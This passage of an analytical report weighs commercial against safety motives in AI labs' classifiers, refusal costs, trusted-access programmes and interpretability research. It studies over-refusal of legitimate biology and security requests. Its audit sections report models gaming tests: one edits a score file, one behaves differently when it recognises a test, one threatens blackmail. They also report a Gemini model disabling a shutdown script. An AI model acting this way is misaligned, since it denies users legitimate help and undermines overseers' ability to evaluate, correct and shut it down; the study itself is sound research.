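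The evidence on vulnerabilities is weaker still. At the older design's rate, testers would have found about four serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be partly luck. The testers were outsiders, but Anthropic set the questions and graded the answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose reviewers could assess the method but would not normally have access to a company's private traffic.

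### The same figures in dollars and blocked requests

Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on the computing power that answers users' requests, and receives 1 billion requests. If we treat each conversation as a single request, the published figures imply these costs:

| System | Extra computing cost | Requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First system, chemical weapons only | $23.7 million | 3.8 million |
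| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | about $1 million | 500,000 |

The prototype would have refused 440 million requests. With the broader weapons rules, the improved first system would have wrongly blocked 17.4 million.

The like-for-like figures leave the cost saving much the same but show a far smaller drop in blocked requests. If the older design costs $23.7 million, the finished system costs 3.5 per cent of that, or about $830,000, which is close to the figure in the table. The developer therefore saves nearly $23 million in computing. Blocked requests fall only from 730,000 to 500,000 a year, a reduction of 230,000 instead of the 3.3 million that the headline figures suggest.

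Computing was probably the greater expense for the first system. Refusals would have cost as much only if each blocked request lost the company about $6 in business. For the second system, the break-even point is about $2. As computing gets cheaper, lost customers make up more of the remaining cost, and these figures do not measure how many customers leave.

### Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind has used similar methods against cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that monitoring every exchange with a comparably capable model could double the service's running cost. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. When they referred only the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of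 error were wide. They report that their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

Their main probe wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary coding requests and 6.7 per cent of short, harmless questions about security. The researchers measured these rates on test sets they assembled, so we cannot compare them with Anthropic's figures for live traffic.

When setting their thresholds, the researchers treated a one-point rise in false positives on ordinary requests as being as bad as a ten-point rise in missed attacks, or a 25-point rise in false positives on harmless security questions. They give a sound statistical reason, which is that real attacks are rare. These weights also suit a company that would rather inconvenience a few security specialists than its ordinary customers.

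OpenAI's published figures are harder to compare with these. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses a cheap first stage, which checks whether a conversation is about a dangerous subject before a more expensive classifier examines it. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reports that a monitor for the o3 and o4-mini models blocked 98.7 per cent of risky prompts in simulated tests, which measures effectiveness, not cost. OpenAI has also tried to reduce the need for refusals. Its system card for GPT-5 describes training the model to give as much help as it safely can, for example by answering a biology question in general terms.

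### Two readings of the cost-cutting

Anthropic switched on classifiers of this kind for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, about eight months before it published the cheaper design. The two papers give only a rough idea of the overhead at that time. Opus 4's list price was five times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so if costs follow prices, the first system's classifiers would have added about 5 per cent. But if the new system's 1 per cent overhead is 3.5 per cent of the older design's, the older design would have added nearly 29 per cent. The gap suggests that the published figures do not all count computing costs the same way.

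Even the lower estimate is a substantial recurring cost. Unless customers chose Claude because of the classifiers, this cost refutes the strict version of the commercial account, in which developers adopt only measures with a direct payoff.

The broad version of the commercial account is easier to defend. Anthropic's safety framework allowed the company to release more dangerous models only if it had adequate safeguards, and Anthropic said it hoped the classifiers would meet that condition. The classifiers therefore helped Anthropic sell a more capable model without breaking a promise, which is a foreseeable payoff. But the promise was voluntary, so a defender of the commercial account would still have to explain why a company interested only in profit made it.

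Anthropic's efforts to cut the cost also fit a commercial explanation. Cunningham and colleagues write that overhead and refusals "limited the deployment viability" of the first system, but Sharma and colleagues had claimed that the same figures left it viable. These claims conflict, and each favours the system its researchers were presenting. They show at least that cost affected whether Anthropic's researchers considered a safeguard usable. The prototype's 44 per cent refusal rate had already ruled it out, however well it resisted attack.

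Yet a company that cared only about safety would also want cheap safeguards, so that it could run them on more models. The exchange classifier is better evidence of motive, because the researchers accepted a 50 per cent increase in computing cost to fix weaknesses in the older design, and only later found a way to reduce it. They report its refusal rate on production traffic, so Anthropic seems to have run it on real requests, though perhaps only as a trial. A company that wanted the cheapest safeguard it could defend in public would have had little reason to do that.

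Now that the safeguard's overhead has fallen to 1 per cent, Anthropic's decision to keep it is weak evidence of any motive beyond profit. A stronger test is how many legitimate customers a developer will turn away. Anthropic turned some away when Claude Fable 5 blocked biology requests.

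## What legitimate users lost when biology and cybersecurity requests were blocked

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it was the most capable model the company had offered to the general public, but biologists could hardly use it. Classifiers diverted almost every biology question, and many about cybersecurity, to the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Customers and independent testers could see this happening, whereas the evidence on the running costs of classifiers comes only from the company. Their observations can show which users lost what, but not directly why Anthropic accepted the loss.

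### What the classifiers blocked at launch

Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Fable 5 had the full set of classifiers, while Claude Mythos 5 had some switched off, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request to Fable went to Opus 4.8 instead. Software developers using Fable through the API got a refusal unless they had set up this fallback themselves.

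Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it blocked more because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, without any training for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

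Legitimate and harmful research can look alike in a single request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. But outsiders can do little to check how much danger the blocking prevents. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong post about the next version of the model, points out that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of that version's chemical and biological risks.

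Anthropic deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests it considered probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this safety margin as much larger than at any previous launch. In the month before release, the company also moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem, an expense that figures for computing costs leave out.

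Three weeks later Anthropic tightened the cybersecurity safeguards again. Amazon researchers had found a way around them, and the US government had responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. A new classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. By Anthropic's account, several weaker models could find the same software flaws the technique exposed. Customers therefore faced more interruptions for what was probably a small gain in security.

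### Why the reported rates differ

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects measurements from independent testers, all of them higher than Anthropic's figures. The testers include Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, which compare models, and the team behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks.

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Share diverted or refused |
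|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customers' sessions with any fallback | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in an index made up of ten tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks with checkable results | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Anthropic's figure and Vals AI's are compatible because most customers rarely ask about biology or security. Suppose 3,000 of 100,000 sessions concern those subjects, and the classifiers interrupt 95 per cent of them and 1 per cent of the rest. Only 3.8 per cent of all sessions would then involve a fallback, although specialists would be interrupted in nearly all their sessions on these subjects. Biologists who heard about the blocking also had a reason to take their questions elsewhere, which would lower the overall rate further.

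The session figure also doesn't show how much work the classifiers interrupted, because a session counts once whether they diverted one request or fifty. Artificial Analysis counted tasks instead. Most of the fallbacks it recorded were on science questions, which probably make up a larger share of its index than of ordinary customers' work.

Vals AI scored Fable with and without Opus 4.8 as a fallback. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18 per cent with the fallback and ranked second. When Vals AI counted refusals as wrong answers, Fable's score fell to 55.56 per cent and it ranked 94th. Fable must therefore have refused at least 37 per cent of the questions. On Vals AI's general index of economically useful work, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent, so users doing that kind of work would hardly have noticed the classifiers.

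The figure for Agents' Last Exam is harder to interpret. Fable passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it completed alone, 17.6 per cent of those Opus 4.8 took over, and 22.0 per cent overall. If the overall rate counts every task equally, Opus took over about 15 per cent of tasks, not 35. The testers may have counted refusals and completed tasks differently.

A customer whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 still gets an answer, so they lose only the difference in quality between the two models. Programmers also lost some performance. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1, the September successor, scored 55.8 per cent on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9 per cent.

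### What student cyber defenders asked for

Benchmark questions are a poor guide to what customers need, because testers choose them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) instead examines 2,390 requests from a competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Most of the researchers were at the AI data company Scale AI. Every request had a legitimate purpose. The study covered three models from 2024 and counted 291 refusals, or 12.2 per cent.

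Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent of requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Meta's Llama 3.3 6.6 per cent. The models refused 43.8 per cent of requests about hardening a system (tightening its settings against attack), 34.3 per cent of those about analysing malicious software and none about reading system logs. They refused 30.5 per cent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of the others.

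The models refused 21.8 per cent of students' requests that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6 per cent of those that did not. One possible reason is that attackers often falsely claim to have permission, so a model may learn to refuse requests that include such claims. When Campbell and colleagues reworded refused requests to remove the claim, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent. However, they don't report resending the same requests unchanged. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so chance could explain some of the fall.

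The 12.2 per cent is probably too high. That figure includes answers that were merely vague or suggested asking a professional. The researchers also identified refusals by searching answers for set phrases, including "could be used for", which might easily appear in a helpful answer. Three of them checked 200 answers by hand and classed 35 per cent as refusals, whereas the software had classed 50 per cent as refusals. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary for general readers, wrongly describes all 12.2 per cent as outright refusals.

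Campbell and colleagues say they compared each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they do not report the result, so it is unclear whether the refusals harmed the students. The study also does not show that the developers meant to turn defenders away, because their models may have learned a crude idea of what counts as dangerous. Fable 5 is better evidence about motive, because Anthropic expected the false positives and launched it anyway.

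### Complaints and corrections

Researchers objected swiftly once they learned that Fable would send their questions to an Opus model, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. The most serious complaint concerned public health. Digital Trends, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. This second-hand account does not name the model or say whether this affected anybody's health.

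On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Its staff had rewritten the rules with advice from internal and external experts, describing harmless uses in more detail. Anthropic said biology fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent in its own tests. Fable could now help people interpret laboratory results or learn biology, and could give doctors and nurses more support. It still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, now to the newer Claude Opus 5. The company acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

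If people were asking much the same questions before and after the update, about 85 per cent of the original biology fallbacks were on questions that Anthropic later decided Fable could answer. Anthropic's August announcement applied this figure to all biology fallbacks, but in September the company applied it only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the September description is right, the overall fall in biology fallbacks would be smaller, and researchers might have seen no improvement.

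Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity restrictions with Fable 5.1. Users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session, partly because the model could now search for software vulnerabilities. It still could not write code to exploit them or carry out penetration tests, in which a security specialist attacks a client's system to find weaknesses. Part of the reduction in interruptions probably came from undoing the extra blocking that Anthropic had introduced in June.

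The broadest biology restrictions were in force for about two months, but customers used the model under them for only about six weeks because Anthropic had suspended it for almost three weeks of that time. The loss for everyday questions was therefore large but short-lived. Professional biologists went without the model's help in their field for much longer.

### Data retention and lost business

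Some businesses also had to give up their privacy terms to use Fable 5. Banks, hospitals and law firms often buy AI services with zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their requests or the model's answers. Anthropic required 30 days' storage for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even when customers used the models through another company's cloud service. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned that the rule overrode existing agreements and offered no way to opt out. Anthropic explained that nothing changed for ordinary subscribers, because it already stored their conversations.

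The safety case for storage is that attackers can spread a job across many sessions and accounts, and a system that deletes each exchange after checking it cannot connect the pieces. Anthropic promised not to train models on the stored data and to log every time its staff viewed it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, still declined to run its verified tests on Fable because it did not want to hand over its secret questions.

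Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* concedes that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention. It announces a replacement that Anthropic designed with more than 100 customers. Customers will keep the data in their own cloud storage, where Anthropic's automated systems will scan it and send any warnings to the customer's own staff. Anthropic will not charge for the service.

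This reversal looks commercial. It came less than three months after launch, and CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* names Microsoft among the companies that had reacted to the original rule. The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* reports that an Anthropic employee confirmed the company's plan the day after OpenAI announced a way to monitor its own models without keeping customers' data. Anthropic must have started work on its plan earlier, since it had already consulted so many customers, but competition may have influenced when it announced the plan.

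Until the new system is ready, eligible businesses can use Fable with zero data retention. For these customers, Anthropic has given up the stored record that it said effective detection required. The exemption went to the customers with the most bargaining power. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June rule still applies to subscribers who are not enterprise customers.

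None of these accounts includes a figure for lost sales, which would be hard to calculate. Anthropic withdrew Fable three days after launch, so a drop in revenue could reflect the suspension rather than the safeguards. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity, and planned to remove Fable from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it when capacity allowed. A company that cannot serve everyone loses less by turning some customers away, because it can use the same chips to serve others. And in Anthropic's own apps, a biologist whose question went to Opus was still using an Anthropic product.

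### Blocking, waiting or releasing without safeguards

Whether the blocking was a commercial sacrifice depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. As an invented example, suppose Fable would earn $100 million a month without safeguards, broad classifiers would reduce that by 5 per cent, and precise ones would take two more months to build.

| Decision | Revenue over two months |
|---|---|
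| Release without safeguards | $200 million |
| Release with broad classifiers | $190 million |
| Wait for precise classifiers | $0 |

The broad classifiers cost the company $10 million compared with releasing without safeguards, but earn it $190 million compared with waiting. Anthropic compares its own choice with waiting. It said that holding Fable back until the safeguards were much better would have delayed general access by weeks or months. At launch it had said that it wanted to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". A company that had already ruled out release without safeguards could have made the same choice for money alone.

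Forrester's analysts doubted that waiting was realistic, arguing that a company close to going public would never keep its best model to itself indefinitely. If they are right, the benefit of an earlier launch is smaller than it seems, because Anthropic would have launched at about the same time anyway. The question is then how strict its safeguards had to be.

Anthropic could also have released Fable on the same day with the narrow biology classifiers it already used on earlier models, an option neither comparison includes. Compared with that option, the broad classifiers turned away legitimate biologists without making the launch any earlier. A company concerned only with direct payoff would have had good reason to keep the narrow ones.

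An indirect payoff is still possible. A disaster involving Fable would have damaged the company badly, and the government might have intervened if the model's safeguards were too weak. Anthropic was already working closely with US officials before launch. The government did intervene within days, over a bypass that Anthropic considered minor. That intervention came too late to explain the original decision, but it suggests that a company could reasonably have feared one.

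Anthropic also badly wanted the biology market. The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) reports that the company had built a laboratory for physical experiments, launched a product called Claude Science and bought Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. Blocking most biology questions in its leading model therefore had a higher commercial cost than the share of sessions suggests. The company was trying to give outside researchers access, and nothing in the record shows that it blocked them to gain an advantage, though a competitor might argue that Anthropic's own scientists could use the unrestricted model while rivals could not.

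The case is therefore strong evidence against the strict version of the commercial account but weaker evidence against the broad version, because Anthropic could foresee large indirect benefits from preventing misuse and began to reduce the burden on customers within weeks.

### Protecting the model from copying

One of Fable's classifiers had a much clearer commercial purpose. It detected attempts at distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, and sent those requests to Opus 4.8. A competitor can use thousands of fake accounts to distill a model on a large scale without paying for the research behind it.

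Anthropic presented the distillation classifier as a safety measure too. It said it had found large-scale attempts to copy Claude for competing models in authoritarian countries, whose developers might release the result without safeguards. The concern is reasonable, since a copy of Fable without classifiers would defeat their purpose. But a company that cared nothing about safety would also want to stop competitors from copying its most valuable asset, so the distillation classifier is weak evidence of motive. Such a company would, by contrast, have had far less reason to turn away biologists who were willing to pay.

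Anthropic strengthened these protections in Fable 5.1. People who opened new API accounts could no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's reasoning, which blocked a known method of copying. Anthropic introduced the change gradually to limit disruption, temporarily exempted existing accounts, and expected it to affect only a small number of customers' software. Biologists had no such transition period. The measure that most clearly protected Anthropic's business therefore disrupted customers much less than the one intended to prevent biological weapons. One would expect the opposite if the company accepted lost business only to protect its own revenue.

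### Trusted access as a remedy and a sales channel

A trusted access programme gives vetted users a model with some of its safeguards lifted. It is the obvious remedy for false positives, because a company can check who a customer is and what work they do, while a classifier uses only the conversation. It also brings back customers the company would otherwise lose to blocked requests.

Anthropic gave cyber defenders access first, letting organisations that already had Mythos Preview move to Mythos 5 on launch day. In June it said that some biologists would get access in the coming weeks, but by September it had enrolled only the first participants, in partnership with the US government, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. In August Anthropic had also started giving scientists cheaper access to Claude. *Expanding support for scientists* describes an initial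 10,000 seats, but scientists who used them for research biology still got answers from an Opus model.

Anthropic does not seem to have used the restrictions to charge specialists more. Mythos 5 cost the same as Fable 5, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which was less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Vetted customers had to spend time applying, but they paid nothing extra to have safeguards lifted. The programmes have since become a regular way of selling the model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a later version for vetted security teams and life scientists, priced from $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, with a faster service at twice the price.

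OpenAI has similar arrangements. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, it acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. The programme is for selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, and the company considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. A small laboratory without such an agreement does not qualify, however careful it is. OpenAI also has a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Liu, who had enrolled in it, compares it with Anthropic's programme in the blog post *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*.

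The programmes fit the commercial account well because both companies gain customers through them. A developer interested only in profit would want to sell to reliable customers whom its classifiers had blocked. But it would have less reason to set up the classifiers, or to keep professional biologists waiting for months while it vetted them.

OpenAI seems to have been less willing to block biology questions to begin with. Digital Trends, again summarising the Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI's executives were reluctant to have models refuse many such questions because public-health workers and drug researchers depend on the answers. Many of these people are paying customers or potential ones, so the reported reason could reflect concern for public health, sales, or both.

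## What laboratories spend on interpretability and what they get for it

Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, is the standard example of safety research funded without a commercial return. For years it supported no product, whereas a misuse classifier protects a model that a company is already selling. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, from early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive says the work had "no commercial value" for its first four years and that some value was only just beginning to emerge. He adds that Anthropic kept a team on it throughout and published all its results.

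Amodei was answering a question about cynics who dismiss Anthropic's mission as marketing, so he had a reason to choose a flattering example. Outsiders can partly check his example by looking at what the methods do, who uses them and when they became useful.

### Three methods on small examples

Developers are "sort of growing" a language model, as Alex Mallen of the safety organisation Redwood Research puts it in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Researchers who want to know why a model gave an answer have to study its activations. Some neurons, which are single positions in a layer's list of activations, stand for one concept, as researchers once hoped all of them would. But Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), recalls that most neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. A model can store more concepts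 than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, which researchers call superposition.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo superposition. It rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features, taken from a very long list, and then rebuilds the original activations from them. Researchers train it to minimise

reconstruction error + λ × (sum of feature strengths)

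where λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and the list contains features for dogs (1, 0), courts (0, 1) and poetry (0.7, 0.7). The autoencoder could rebuild the activations (0.7, 0.7) from 0.7 of dogs and 0.7 of courts, a total strength of 1.4, or from 1.0 of poetry alone. The penalty favours poetry. In practice the features come without names, and researchers or another AI model work out what each one means from the texts that activate it.

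Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei suspects that even a small model contains a billion or more concepts, in which case the 30 million would be about 3 per cent of them.

Circuit tracing follows how features activate one another. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the Dallas feature activates a Texas feature, and Texas and "capital" together activate Austin. The trace shows the intermediate step, Texas, which never appears in the answer. When Amodei wrote, researchers had found only a few circuits by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

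Linear probes, the weighted sums that Anthropic and Google also use in their classifiers, are much simpler than sparse autoencoders. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to look for whatever concepts are present, and a probe to look for one concept they have chosen and collected examples of. A probe for harmful intent on the same two neurons might have weights of 2 and −1. A request with activations (3, 1) would then score 5 and one with (1, 3) would score −1, so a threshold of 2 would flag the first and pass the second.

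### Staff, computing power and money

There are no public figures for what Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI spends on interpretability, how many people work on it or how much computing power they use. The indirect evidence is best for Anthropic. A slide summary by Liang (2026) lists 16 authors, all at Anthropic, for the company's main interpretability paper of July 2026. *Anthropic*, Palazzolo's organisation chart for The Information, puts the company at about 3,000 people in May 2026, so the 16 authors make up roughly half of one per cent of its staff. The whole interpretability team is probably larger, since this was a single project.

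Anthropic's undated job advertisement for a *Research Manager, Interpretability* describes the team as fast-growing but doesn't give its size. It offers a base salary of $340,000 to $425,000. Sixteen people at the bottom of that range would cost $5.4 million a year before shares, benefits and computing power.

The cost of computing power is harder to estimate. An engineering post by Anthropic gives no cost figure, but it explains how to shuffle datasets too large for one machine's memory by splitting them among many jobs, which suggests that training sparse autoencoders on a large model is a serious engineering project.

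Published output is another rough guide to spending. In November 2026 Anthropic's website listed 231 posts from seven teams, of which 35, or 15 per cent, were from interpretability. In an earlier count of all three companies' safety papers, Delaney and colleagues found a share of 24 per cent. The two counts cover different kinds of publication, and neither measures spending directly.

Less is known about the other two companies. A 2025 progress report from Google DeepMind's team, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, has eight authors. OpenAI's *Researcher, Interpretability*, another undated advertisement, offers $295,000 to $445,000 plus shares but does not give the team's size. OpenAI's former Superalignment team also included people working on interpretability.

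These numbers are small for the companies but large relative to the field. Robert Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Anthropic can therefore employ a sizeable share of the world's specialists for a very small part of its budget, so its current spending is weak evidence of its motives. The sacrifice was proportionally larger in the company's earlier years. Anthropic had roughly 300 employees in December 2023, so a hypothetical team of ten would have been over 3 per cent of its staff.

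### The reasons companies give

Amodei wants interpretability mainly because training might produce a model that deceives people. Such a model's answers and behaviour would be poor evidence of what it is doing, and he compares relying on them to asking somebody whether they are a terrorist. He wants a "brain scan" that could find a tendency to lie, a drive for power or a vulnerability to jailbreaks before a model's release. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027. He was less confident about when the method would mature, but estimated five to ten years and feared that very powerful AI would arrive first.

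Scientific interest also keeps the work going. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from MIT, Harvard and King's College London, who have no model to sell. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's team, warns that curiosity-driven research is probably over-represented because so many researchers find it appealing. A company that offers such work may recruit good people more easily, a benefit covered by the staff term, *S*, in the economists' decision rule. Amodei's essay advertises vacancies on Anthropic's team, but there is no public evidence of how many people joined to do this research, or whether they would have accepted other work.

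Amodei also writes in the essay that Anthropic will try to apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations. His example is mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. Banks and operators of safety-critical systems also avoid models whose errors they cannot bound.

This passage weakens Amodei's claim of disinterest less than it seems to. He is addressing competitors, and in the next sentence he tells them to invest more in interpretability if they don't want Anthropic to have the advantage. A company protecting a commercial lead would not normally explain how to close it. Amodei was probably appealing to his rivals' self-interest to get them to fund safety research. But because he put an expected payoff in writing, Anthropic's spending on interpretability from April 2025 at the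 latest no longer counts as research without a foreseeable return.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. The researchers had no list of a model's true features to compare their results with, so they could not tell how well the autoencoders worked. Smith and colleagues therefore tested them on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

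Researchers trained probes on 4,046 requests, some disguised with jailbreaks, and tested them on 3,850 requests from other datasets, with jailbreaks not used in training. Some probes used the model's raw activations, and others used only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers expected the probes that used features to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

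Instead, the ordinary linear probe did better on the unfamiliar requests. It scored about 0.999, where 1 means that it ranked every harmful request above every harmless one. Probes that used five or more autoencoder features did nearly as well on familiar requests but worse on unfamiliar ones, partly because the autoencoders lost information. Even an ordinary probe scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar requests when the researchers gave it the activations rebuilt by the autoencoders instead of the originals.

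Sparse autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues find a fault in their data. One feature that separated the two classes well turned out to respond to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected the data before the comparison, which also helped the ordinary probe. They still decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

Other work supports their doubts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple alternatives could do about as well as the autoencoders, even at spotting faulty data, though two of its five authors also worked on the Google DeepMind study. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used an artificial test in which the true features were known, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of them.

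Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, interpreted the probe results differently. He argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not beat an ordinary probe at this task, so the results were weak evidence against sparse autoencoders in particular. He also argued that using a probe only to classify requests is not really interpretability, because nobody has to understand what the probe has found. On that view, the results should lower expectations of interpretability as a whole. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, replied that the probe results were only one reason for the change. He said that several other attempts to use sparse autoencoders had failed and that the few successes seemed contrived.

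By the end of 2025 the team had given up full reverse-engineering of models as its main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to choose a measurable task connected to making advanced AI safe, try the simplest methods first, and reconsider after about two weeks if nothing promising has emerged. In one case the team investigated why Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority, it always complied, and they did not need to examine its activations.

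The failed experiments are enough to explain this change, though the published record cannot rule out private pressure from Google. The researchers dropped an elegant method that was not useful and kept useful ones that took few resources, as the commercial account would predict. But the team defined usefulness as helping to prepare for artificial general intelligence, which it distinguished from applied work such as monitoring current misuse, and none of its stated reasons for the change concerns customers.

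A test of usefulness can still favour commercially useful work, even if nobody intends it to. Researchers who need results quickly tend to prefer methods that work on today's models, and those methods are also the easiest to build into products. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become a convert to probes, and Google now has probes in Gemini. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision* objected that researchers who reason this way will miss important discoveries, because the uses of such discoveries are nearly impossible to predict. The team accepted that this might be true, but thought too many researchers were already working on open-ended questions.

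### Audits before release

Anthropic now regularly uses interpretability to audit new models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) discusses the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved 0 per cent of the time in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved differently when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found the direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, a technique called steering. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than this simpler method.

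Anthropic had its researchers check a flattering score of 0 per cent, then published the worse result. A company that wanted only a good safety score could have skipped the check. A defender of the commercial explanation can reply that it is cheaper to find a fault before customers do, and that candour earns trust. Both are plausible indirect payoffs, but neither makes the model more attractive to someone comparing test scores.

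In July 2026 Anthropic introduced another auditing tool. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, describes the Jacobian lens, which lists words that a model's activations make it more likely to say, now or later. Let *h* be the activations at one layer and *f* those at the last layer. The researchers measure how a small change in *h* alters *f*, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

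*J* = average of ∂*f*/∂*h*

They then apply the model's own final step, a matrix *W* that turns activations into a score for every word:

scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

Here norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The average matters because it picks out words the model tends to produce across many contexts, rather than in one prompt.

In a simple example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, which shows that the pattern was part of how the model reached its answer.

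Anthropic used the lens in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Auditors had asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model wrote the false values. The edit was already visible in the model's output, so the lens only added evidence about intent. The lens revealed more in a test where Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to blackmail an executive. The model never did so at first, but it sometimes threatened blackmail after researchers suppressed patterns such as "fake" and "fictional".

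Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens gives an incomplete picture. In its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Anthropic reported the audits itself. Outsiders cannot repeat them without access to Claude's activations, but they can test the method with the code Anthropic released. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

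The same paper suggests a use in training. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, and its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. If the method works on a large scale, it could make a model more dependable for customers, which would be a direct payoff from a theory of how models reason.

### Companies that sell interpretability

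Investors have begun to treat interpretability as a business. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* describes a 2025 funding round, less than a year after the company's founding, to expand its research and develop a platform called Ember with customers. Anthropic was among the investors. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports that the company raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The company offers to help customers understand and edit what happens inside their models. Its valuation reflects what investors expect, and the funding announcements do not show how much customers pay.

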